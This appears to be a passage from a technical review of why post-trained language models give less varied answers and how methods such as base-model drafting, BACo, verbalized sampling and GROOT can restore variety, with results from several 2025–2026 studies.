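Shypula and colleagues tested the same idea with programs. They wrote 108 tasks that specified only the program's input, letting the model decide what to compute, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs were duplicates if all their results matched.

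Preference-trained models scored higher on this measure than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, because many more of their programs were valid. But among valid programs, they produced more duplicates than the supervised models.

Suppose 32 samples from one model contain 8 valid programs, all different, and 32 from another contain 24 valid programs of 12 kinds. The second model produces more kinds of program, but half of its valid output is repetition. The actual score also treats a pair as different when only one of the two programs is valid, so it is not a pure count like this.

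The Olmo study measures how much of the loss is error removal on six tasks with checkable answers. Karouzos and colleagues calculated the drop in semantic diversity twice, once for all answers and once for correct answers only. If diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss would be true narrowing. They found large differences between tasks:

| Task | Share of the drop that persists among correct answers |
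|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (the problems used to test Codex) | under 10% |

Error removal therefore explains nearly all of the diversity loss on HumanEval, a programming test, but very little of it on instruction following. The HumanEval figure may be too favourable because text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. When Karouzos and colleagues compared syntax trees instead, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs had an average distance of 0.53. Correct programs from the base and RL-Zero models reached 0.89, but on a different test, MBPP, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

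True narrowing is also associated with smaller gains from majority voting. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, but much of that difference arises because Think was already at 93%. A fairer test used algebra problems on which two versions each solved about 49% at the first attempt. The version with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

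### Narrow fine-tuning data

A model that imitates examples with little variety should produce less varied output itself. The Think model lost 62% of its diversity in the stage where it learned from two teachers, while the Instruct model, which learned from more sources, lost 38%. This comparison is suggestive but not a clean test, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and regained some of the diversity that Think had lost.

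The data may also explain why studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization reduced it. By contrast, Fortier and colleagues found that four Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models already gave very similar answers to the Hivemind questions after supervised fine-tuning, which left little diversity for later stages to remove.

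Many models write stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes their work.

Springer and colleagues provide more direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning examples are a major cause of lost diversity. When they fine-tuned models on more examples, the models' stories became less varied, and the models that fitted the examples most closely were the least varied. They then tried to separate what a response is about from how it is written. During pretraining, their models learned to write a short list of topics and other features before each document. During fine-tuning, the models learned to write good responses from such lists, but the training loss ignored the lists themselves, to keep the examples from narrowing the choice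 of content. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

Training on one-sided data can also make a model worse at giving the other side's answers on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to.

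Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training the model only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability. The experiments used deliberately one-sided data, so ordinary post-training may do less harm.

### Preferences already present in the base model

Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences that a model acquired in pretraining. They tested this with metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other topics, none of which used the comparisons they were looking for. The fine-tuned model still favoured a particular comparison for four of the five topics.

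Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and drew 100 new metaphors per topic:

- When the added metaphor used the model's favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors.
- When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%.
- When it compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model did not pick it up at all. It went on comparing time to a river 48% of the time.

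The results from Fortier and colleagues suggest that a model needs much less training data to learn a familiar idea than an unfamiliar one. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned the implausible time metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it.

They also found narrow answers in base models that had received no fine-tuning. When the prompt simply introduced a metaphor about time and left it unfinished, Llama 3.1 completed it in many ways, from a rubber band to a worm. When the same prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", most completions used one comparison. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic under that prompt:

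| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The diversity of a base model's output therefore depends on the context. Part of the measured gap between base and aligned models may arise because base models continue many kinds of document, while aligned models always write as an assistant.

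Pretraining does not fix a single outcome, since the favourite comparison sometimes changed between the base model, the fine-tuned model and Meta's finished instruct model. How often a comparison appeared in pretraining text also did not predict the results by itself. These results come from short metaphors on five topics and may not hold for maths solutions, where the Olmo base model's samples were clearly more varied than the finished models'.

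### An objective that favours one answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of itself from before this stage. It tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. For two answers A and B, this gives

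π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

When β is small, a modest difference in reward makes one answer far more likely than another. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of two answers, A and B, that are equally likely at first, where 80% of people prefer A. A standard reward model would score A higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With β = 0.1, the optimal model makes A about a million times as likely as B, so it gives A 99.9999% of the time. Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution without a separate reward model.

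The problem remains even when rewards are equal. If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. An automatic correctness check rewards all correct answers equally, so a correct approach that was a thousand times rarer than another remains a thousand times rarer. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this kind of analysis to argue that correctly optimising the objective produces collapse, whichever algorithm is used. Their remedy rescales the rewards so that the optimal model gives substantial probability to all high-reward answers, and they report more diverse results when they train with it.

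Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes it and that the penalty only opposes it. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. The formula supports part of each view, since a larger β reduces the concentration but also ties the model more closely to the reference. Slocum and colleagues' method lets a developer adjust variety and closeness to the reference separately.

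In the Olmo results, this explanation fits the Instruct model's 23-point drop during preference training, but it cannot explain the drops during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

Because Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, any mixture of correct answers earns the same expected reward, so the objective neither requires nor prevents narrowing among them. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, while reinforcement learning on the Instruct model removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's on GSM8K. The reasoning about the objective assumes a perfectly optimised model, and real training can stop far short of that.

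### Annotators' taste for typical text

People who compare answers may prefer those that sound familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of simple self-distillation, call this typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias, so collecting more preferences of the same kind would not remove it.

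The formula for the optimal model shows what such a bias would do. Suppose that the reward for each answer includes a small bonus, w · log π_ref(y), for being typical. Among equally good answers, the optimal model's probabilities are then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β)

This has the same form as lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. If w equals β, the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Three approaches with shares of 80%, 15% and 5% would shift to about 96%, 3.4% and 0.4%. A developer would then need about 800 samples, instead of 60, for a 95% chance of seeing the rarest one.

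Reward models can also give different scores to answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed with people less well on answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations shrink when scores cover a narrower range. But under this objective with β = 0.1, an arbitrary reward difference of 0.3 between two equally good answers makes one about 20 times as likely as the other if they started out equally likely.

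Typicality bias works through preference data, so it does not directly affect supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It could still have an indirect effect, because other aligned models generated much of Olmo's fine-tuning data, and that data may reflect preferences those models learned from annotators.

### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Yun and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, conclude that these templates cause diversity collapse. The metaphor experiments make this plausible, since a few words in an assistant's style narrowed the output of base models.

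A template is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a fixed format would not explain why the outputs of Springer and colleagues' models became less varied as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. The template may instead cue a style of answering that the training examples have made narrow.

### Sampling training data from an aligned model

Aligned models usually produce a higher share of usable answers than their base models, but those answers vary less. Developers can check whether this matters for their task by sampling a small batch and counting the different approaches among the correct answers. If the correct answers all follow one approach, the sampling budget may be better used on hard problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model kept 54% of the base model's diversity on a set of geometry problems that it solved half the time, but only 36% on GSM8K, where it solved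 92%.

Agreement between samples is a weak check on accuracy here too. On TruthfulQA, majority voting made every Olmo version less accurate, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception that the question was designed to test.

If developers have released intermediate checkpoints, one of them may be a better source of training data than the finished model. Olmo's Instruct model had 62% of the base model's diversity after supervised fine-tuning and 34% at the end of training. An RL-Zero checkpoint keeps even more. On GSM8K, it would need less than twice as many samples as the Think model to supply the same number of correct answers, which is little extra work if software can check them.

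For supervised fine-tuning, Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing answers from several differently trained models instead of one or two. Springer and colleagues found that training on more examples from a narrow set leads to narrower output. A model that trains only on its own answers is especially vulnerable to this effect because it has a single source.

Removing duplicates helps correct the balance, but a single copy of a rare approach may not be enough. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments, it took one example to reinforce a comparison the model already favoured, but five to seven to reinforce an unfamiliar comparison. If the same is true of maths solutions, developers should keep several examples of each rare approach and only a few of the common one.

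## What yields more varied answers than a higher temperature?

Developers can get more varied answers by sampling from a base model, by asking for several answers together, or by having the model plan different approaches before it writes. Planning has the best evidence as a way to produce training data. On programming problems that a small model rarely solved, four samples per problem produced correct programs for 155 problems with planning and for 60 with independent sampling at a temperature of 1.5.

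### Why temperature runs out

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* separates useful variety from mere randomness with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human writing. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. If P(x) is the reference probability of a text x and Q(x) is the model's, then

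recall = Σ_x min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

The number λ sets how strict the measure is. With λ = 1/2, the model fully covers a text if it gives the text at least half its reference probability.

Take the earlier fork with four good tokens, and suppose that all four are equally common in the reference distribution. If an answer contains this fork and either two or ten locks, sampling without truncation gives:

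| T | Precision, two locks | Recall, two locks | Precision, ten locks | Recall, ten locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 98% | 38% | 72% |
| 2.0 | 58% | 92% | 6% | 13% |

With two locks, a moderate increase in temperature improves recall because it makes the rarest good token more likely. With ten locks, recall falls sharply by T = 1.5 because so much probability goes to broken answers, so the output is more random but covers less of what a good writer might produce.

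*Improving Diversity in Language Models* proves a version of this for a simplified model that differs from the reference at only two positions. Under mild conditions, recall falls once the temperature passes a certain point. A more general theorem gives an upper limit on both precision and recall that falls as the temperature rises. At very high temperatures, this limit depends on the fraction of all possible token sequences that are valid, which is tiny because grammar and meaning rule out nearly all of them. The paper proposes changing the training loss so that the model starts with high recall, then lowering the temperature when precision matters more.

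Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested how well temperature can restore lost variety in a real model. They gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo base model the first three tokens of passages from its training data and had it write the next two. They measured variety with a form of the Vendi score that subtracts the variety in the prompts. The real continuations scored 339 and the model's scored 297 without truncation, so even a base model's output can be less varied than the text it was trained on.

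A temperature of about 1.9 closed the diversity gap, but precision was 0.930, compared with 1 for the real text. Wu and Farnia instead sampled ten continuations per prompt and gave more weight to those that added variety, which resulted in a precision of 0.979. For example, when a model completed a sentence about a vibrant North American city, reweighting cut Vancouver's share of the completions from 19.8% to 13.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%.

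The comparison favours reweighting more than it should. Wu and Farnia give no variety score for the reweighted text in this test. In a separate experiment, reweighting raised OLMo's score by only 3%, far less than the 14% needed to close the gap, and a smaller change would naturally do less damage. Wu and Farnia also count it in reweighting's favour that a second language model could predict the reweighted text more easily. But that text was much easier to predict than the real text, while the T = 1.9 text was only slightly harder. Reweighting also cannot add answers that the model never sampled.

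Truncation does not obviously solve the problem either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling and still found much repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this test proves little about decoding. One reason to agree is that their own study found that answers with different ideas can still score above 0.8 for similarity. Another is that min-p removes unlikely tokens, so testing it doesn't show how much variety decoding could add if accuracy were no concern.

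Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. Only 8% of the min-p output and 5% of the nucleus sampling output fell below a similarity of 0.6. This suggests that neither sampler gets far from the aligned model's usual answers, though it doesn't settle the dispute over min-p's merits.

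### A base model drafts and an aligned model refines

Base models usually vary more than aligned models but make more mistakes. Base-Refine (BARE), a method from Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, gives each kind of model the job it does better. It generates whole training examples, such as a maths problem with its solution:

1. A base model reads three examples and writes another in the same format.
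2. The developers repeat this independently until they have, say, 1,000 drafts.
3. An aligned model improves each draft separately. Its instructions are to remove ambiguity and correct errors without changing the theme.
4. The developers fine-tune a model on the refined examples.

In one draft, 45 pupils are going on a trip and each bus holds 23. The base model answered that the school needs one bus and that the other 22 pupils can use the school's van, which the problem didn't mention. The aligned model revised the question to say that the school has no other vehicle and corrected the answer to two buses.

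The base model's maths problems were more varied than the aligned model's, with an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.42, even though Zhu and colleagues sampled the base model at a lower temperature (0.7 against 1). Refinement hardly changed the spread of similarities. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 1,000 examples from each source and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems:

| Source of the training examples | Accuracy |
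|---|---|
| No further training | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct alone | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base alone | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 22.4% |
| Human-written GSM8K training problems | 26.6% |
| Instruct drafts, Instruct refines | 25.4% |
| Base drafts, Instruct refines | 29.8% |
| Instruct drafts, GPT-4o refines | 30.8% |
| Base drafts, GPT-4o refines | 35.8% |

Much of the gain comes from adding a second pass. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 25.4% when the Instruct model refined its own drafts, and by another 4.4 points when it refined the base model's drafts instead. Those 4.4 points represent only 22 test problems, but the base model's drafts helped by a similar amount when GPT-4o did the refining.

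BARE's advantage depends on having few examples to start from. When Zhu and colleagues drew the three examples in each prompt from a larger pool, the Instruct model alone matched BARE once the pool held about 100. On two other tasks, data from the 70B Instruct model alone was already about as useful as BARE's. The GSM8K experiment used 70B models to generate training data for a 1B model, so it did not test self-generated data, though a developer could apply the same steps to a model and its own base version.

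### Base and aligned models write one answer together

Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of model within a single answer. In a preliminary test, ten answers from the Llama 3 8B base model fell into about 8.1 groups with different meanings, while ten from the aligned version fell into 2.6. But a reward model gave the aligned answers an average score of 7.6 and the base answers 1.3. Their method, BACo, chooses between the models at each step. The version that worked best overall follows these rules:

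1. If the aligned model's top choice is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model supplies the next token.
2. Otherwise, if the base model gives its own top choice a probability below a threshold, the base model supplies the token.
3. In all other cases, the aligned model supplies it.

The software switches models only between words, since the two models may split a word into tokens differently. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, and the answers are usually more varied.

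These rules use the base model mainly at forks. Like other rules based on token probabilities, they can wrongly treat uncertainty about a fact as a fork. On GSM8K, though, Wang and colleagues found that BACo gave more variety than the aligned model at similar accuracy.

Plotting quality against variety and measuring the area under each curve allows a comparison of methods over their whole range of settings. Averaged over three sets of open-ended tasks and many pairs of measures, BACo scored 0.40, the best rival method 0.26, and the aligned model at different temperatures 0.19. In the *Artificial Hivemind* test, most of BACo's output was still fairly repetitive, but 15% fell below a similarity of 0.6, about twice as much as with min-p at the same average reward.

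The exact rules seem to matter less than including a base model. On one set of tasks, choosing between the models at random scored 0.45, against 0.47 for the best rules, although the difference was larger for variety in meaning (0.41 against 0.45). Combining two aligned models scored only 0.01. On the same tasks, four human judges rated the quality of BACo's output at 4.0 out of 5, against 2.8 for the aligned model, and found its answers more varied in 79% of comparisons.

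With a high threshold, BACo sometimes ends an answer too early, so developers would need to detect and replace unfinished answers. Wang and colleagues evaluated the answers but did not train a model on them.

### Asking for several answers at once

Independent samples repeat each other partly because the model writes each one without seeing the rest. A developer can instead ask for several different answers in one response, or ask for one new answer at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with independent sampling on GSM8K, all at a temperature of 0.6.

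They measured variety in the working by reducing each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18, and calculating what share of all the steps in a set were distinct. The table gives average accuracy first, then the share of distinct steps:

| Model | Independent | List in one response | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91% / 33% | 90% / 56% | 87% / 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% / 35% | 90% / 64% | 91% / 80% |
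| Qwen3-14B | 94% / 32% | 92% / 57% | 73% / 59% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92% / 48% | 90% / 61% | 89% / 56% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89% / 31% | 73% / 65% | 87% / 62% |

Accuracy usually changed little, but it fell by 21 points when the 14B model wrote one answer at a time and by 16 points when the Thinking model wrote a list.

The scores for lists are too high because smaller sets tend to score higher on this measure. Two identical solutions would score 50%, while five would score 20%. The prompt did not say how many answers to write, and the lists averaged only 2.3 to 3.9 usable answers, compared with more than four for independent sampling. The results for one answer at a time are more reliable because those sets were about as large as the independent ones. The share of distinct steps in them still rose for every model.

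Variety of this kind does not always make better training data. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write new maths problems in similar ways and trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on each set. Accuracy was 22% with independent samples, 25% with problems written several at a time, and 17% with problems written one after another. It reached 33% with BARE, in which a small base model drafts the problems and GPT-4o refines them.

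Zhang and colleagues, who described typicality bias, also proposed verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several possible answers and an estimate of how likely each one is. This can help because the most typical answer to a request for a joke is one particular joke, whereas the most typical answer to a request for five jokes is a list of five.

The estimates are not real sampling probabilities. In an example from Gurung and colleagues, a model listed four approaches to a programming problem with probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 1.40. Only the approach listed at 0.10 led to a working program.

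### Planning the approaches first

Long answers are awkward to list, because four complete programs need a long response and later programs may copy earlier ones. Gurung and colleagues therefore list only the approaches and have the model write each program separately. They adapted verbalized sampling to do this, and also developed a more structured method called GROOT:

1. The model reads a problem and writes a tree of possible decisions. The main branches are different strategies, and smaller branches are choices within a strategy.
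2. It picks four paths through the tree, aiming for both variety and a good chance of success, and describes each one in prose.
3. In a separate call for each path, it receives the problem and the description and writes its reasoning and a program. The prompt tells it to reason as if it had found the approach itself.
4. Software discards any response that mentions the supplied approach, and tests the programs.
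5. The developers fine-tune the model on the original problems and the remaining responses, without the trees or descriptions.

The last step means the trained model needs no special prompt. If the training works, ordinary independent sampling from it should produce more varied attempts.

Splitting the work into planning and programming also lets developers set a different temperature for each. A plan written in prose has few locks, so it can tolerate more randomness than a program. When Gurung and colleagues raised the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2, GROOT solved 169 problems instead of 146, averaged over the program temperatures they tried. Raising the program temperature helped only up to 1. In their main experiments, they used 0.45 for planning and 0.85 for programs.

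The model does not always follow its plans. In one example problem, the task is to count the trains that run entirely within each of many stretches of railway. GROOT's first plan was to check every train for every stretch, which would be too slow. The program written after this plan sorted the trains and kept running totals instead, and it passed. Another program passed although the model had concluded in its plan that the approach was invalid. So the programs may be less varied than the plans, or varied in other ways.

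### Results on hard programming problems

Gurung and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,833 training problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 independent samples. With four samples per problem, GROOT found a correct program for 155 of the problems, while independent sampling found one for 42 at the usual temperature and 60 at T = 1.5.

With 64 samples at T = 1.5, independent sampling solved 379 problems. From this, the paper estimates that independent sampling would need about 26 samples per problem to match GROOT's four, assuming that the number of solved problems grows in proportion to the number of samples. But growth slows as the easier problems run out, and a curve through the results for 4 and 64 samples gives about 17.

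They then trained copies of the model on each dataset and tested them on hard problems from two collections that they had not used for training. As before, "hard" means that the original model had solved the problem at most twice in 64 attempts. The scores are averages over the two collections:

| Training data | Examples | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Independent, 4 samples, correct | 44 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
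| Independent, 64 samples, correct | 749 | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| Independent, 64 samples at T = 1.5, correct | 1,080 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, 4 samples, correct | 220 | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Verbalized sampling, 4 samples, correct | 194 | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| Independent, 4 samples, wrong | about 7,000 | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| GROOT, 4 samples, wrong | about 7,000 | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Verbalized sampling, 4 samples, wrong | about 7,000 | 1.1% | 14.8% |

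Training on about 200 correct programs from planned approaches improved the model far more than training on 1,080 from independent sampling. Even the wrong programs from planned approaches helped more. The best result for independent sampling was 9.2%, from eight samples per problem at T = 1.5, still well below the result for every planned dataset.

The sample counts don't include the call that writes the plans. Gurung and colleagues estimate that, with this call included, four planned samples take about as much compute as five independent ones. Neither 8 nor 64 independent samples closed the gap, so this omission cannot explain the result.

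Planning also compared well with a much larger teacher. Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, wrote four independent answers to each problem. For this test, Gurung and colleagues let the trained models write up to about 16,000 tokens, twice the usual limit. The table gives pass@64 on the same hard problems:

| Method, 4 samples | The 4B model's own answers | The 235B teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
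| Independent | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| GROOT | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 22.8% | 17.7% |

The advantage disappeared on new problems from the collection used for training. The model trained on the teacher's independent answers had a pass@64 of 39.3% on these problems, compared with 39.5% for GROOT and 40.3% for verbalized sampling with the small model's own answers. With the usual length limit, training on the teacher's answers gave clearly better results on the same problems.

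The advantage of the small model's own plans over a teacher's may also be specific to Qwen. When Gurung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nemotron 3 Nano, another 4-billion-parameter model, planned answers from a 120-billion-parameter teacher worked best. The teacher's answers raised pass@64 to 25.7% with GROOT and 27.4% with verbalized sampling, compared with 19.9% and 20.8% for the small model's own planned answers.

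### Does variety matter more than correctness?

Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than correctness. The main evidence is the results for wrong programs. Dataset size does not explain these results, because a similar number of wrong programs from independent sampling had almost no effect.

Correctness still helped. For both methods and both sample sizes, training only on correct programs gave a higher pass@64 than training on all the programs or only on the wrong ones. With four samples, keeping only the correct programs instead of all of them raised pass@64 from 12.3% to 15.5% for GROOT and from 12.5% to 17.5% for verbalized sampling. It also cut the training set from more than 7,000 examples to about 200.

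Differences of 2 points may mean little in these tests. With verbalized sampling, the set of all programs and the set of wrong programs differ in only about 3% of their examples, yet the models trained on them scored 12.5% and 14.8%. The gap between planned and independent data is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Another explanation is that planned answers taught the model to reason for longer. After training on independent samples, the model hit the usual limit of about 8,000 tokens in 3% of its answers. After training on planned samples, it did so in 28% with GROOT and 33% with verbalized sampling. Longer reasoning could help on hard problems even if every answer used the same approach. This would also explain why wrong programs were useful, and it fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason at length.

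Gurung and colleagues judged the variety of their training data by its effects, not by counting the approaches in it. One such effect, higher pass@64, could also come from longer reasoning. A useful control would give the model the same plan for all four answers to a problem. If training on those answers worked as well, variety would not be the cause of the improvement.

Their second task offers a fairer comparison of good and bad examples, because it used training sets of equal size for each method. The model planned the next 200 or so words of a novel, and a plan scored well if it made the real passage easier for the model to predict. The table shows how often at least one of 32 plans for a passage improved the prediction by 10% or more:

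| Sampling method | Trained on the best plans | Trained on the worst plans |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| GROOT | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Verbalized sampling | 16.4% | 13.4% |

The worst of the planned examples again did better than the best independent ones, but by much less than the best planned examples did. For GROOT, about two thirds of the advantage over the best independent plans disappeared when the training plans were poor.

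The large gains also apply only to problems that the model rarely solves. On the full programming tests, GROOT raised pass@64 from 34.3% to 40.9% but lowered pass@1 from 21.8% to 20.6%. Some of that loss came from unfinished answers. With the longer limit, pass@1 was 22.1%, slightly higher than for the model trained on independent samples (21.5%). Scores on the hardest problems barely changed, with pass@64 rising from 2.0% to 2.4% in the top difficulty tier of one collection.

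Reinforcement learning did not always preserve the advantage. With Qwen, it raised GROOT's pass@64 on the hard problems from 15.5% to 18.0% but lowered verbalized sampling's from 17.5% to 16.0%. Both stayed ahead of the model first trained on four independent samples per problem, which reached 10.9%. With Nemotron, verbalized sampling reached 33.6%, independent sampling 33.3% and GROOT 31.0%. The Nemotron model trained with verbalized sampling still learned faster, reaching a pass@8 of 40% on validation problems after 28 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 64 steps for the one trained on independent samples.
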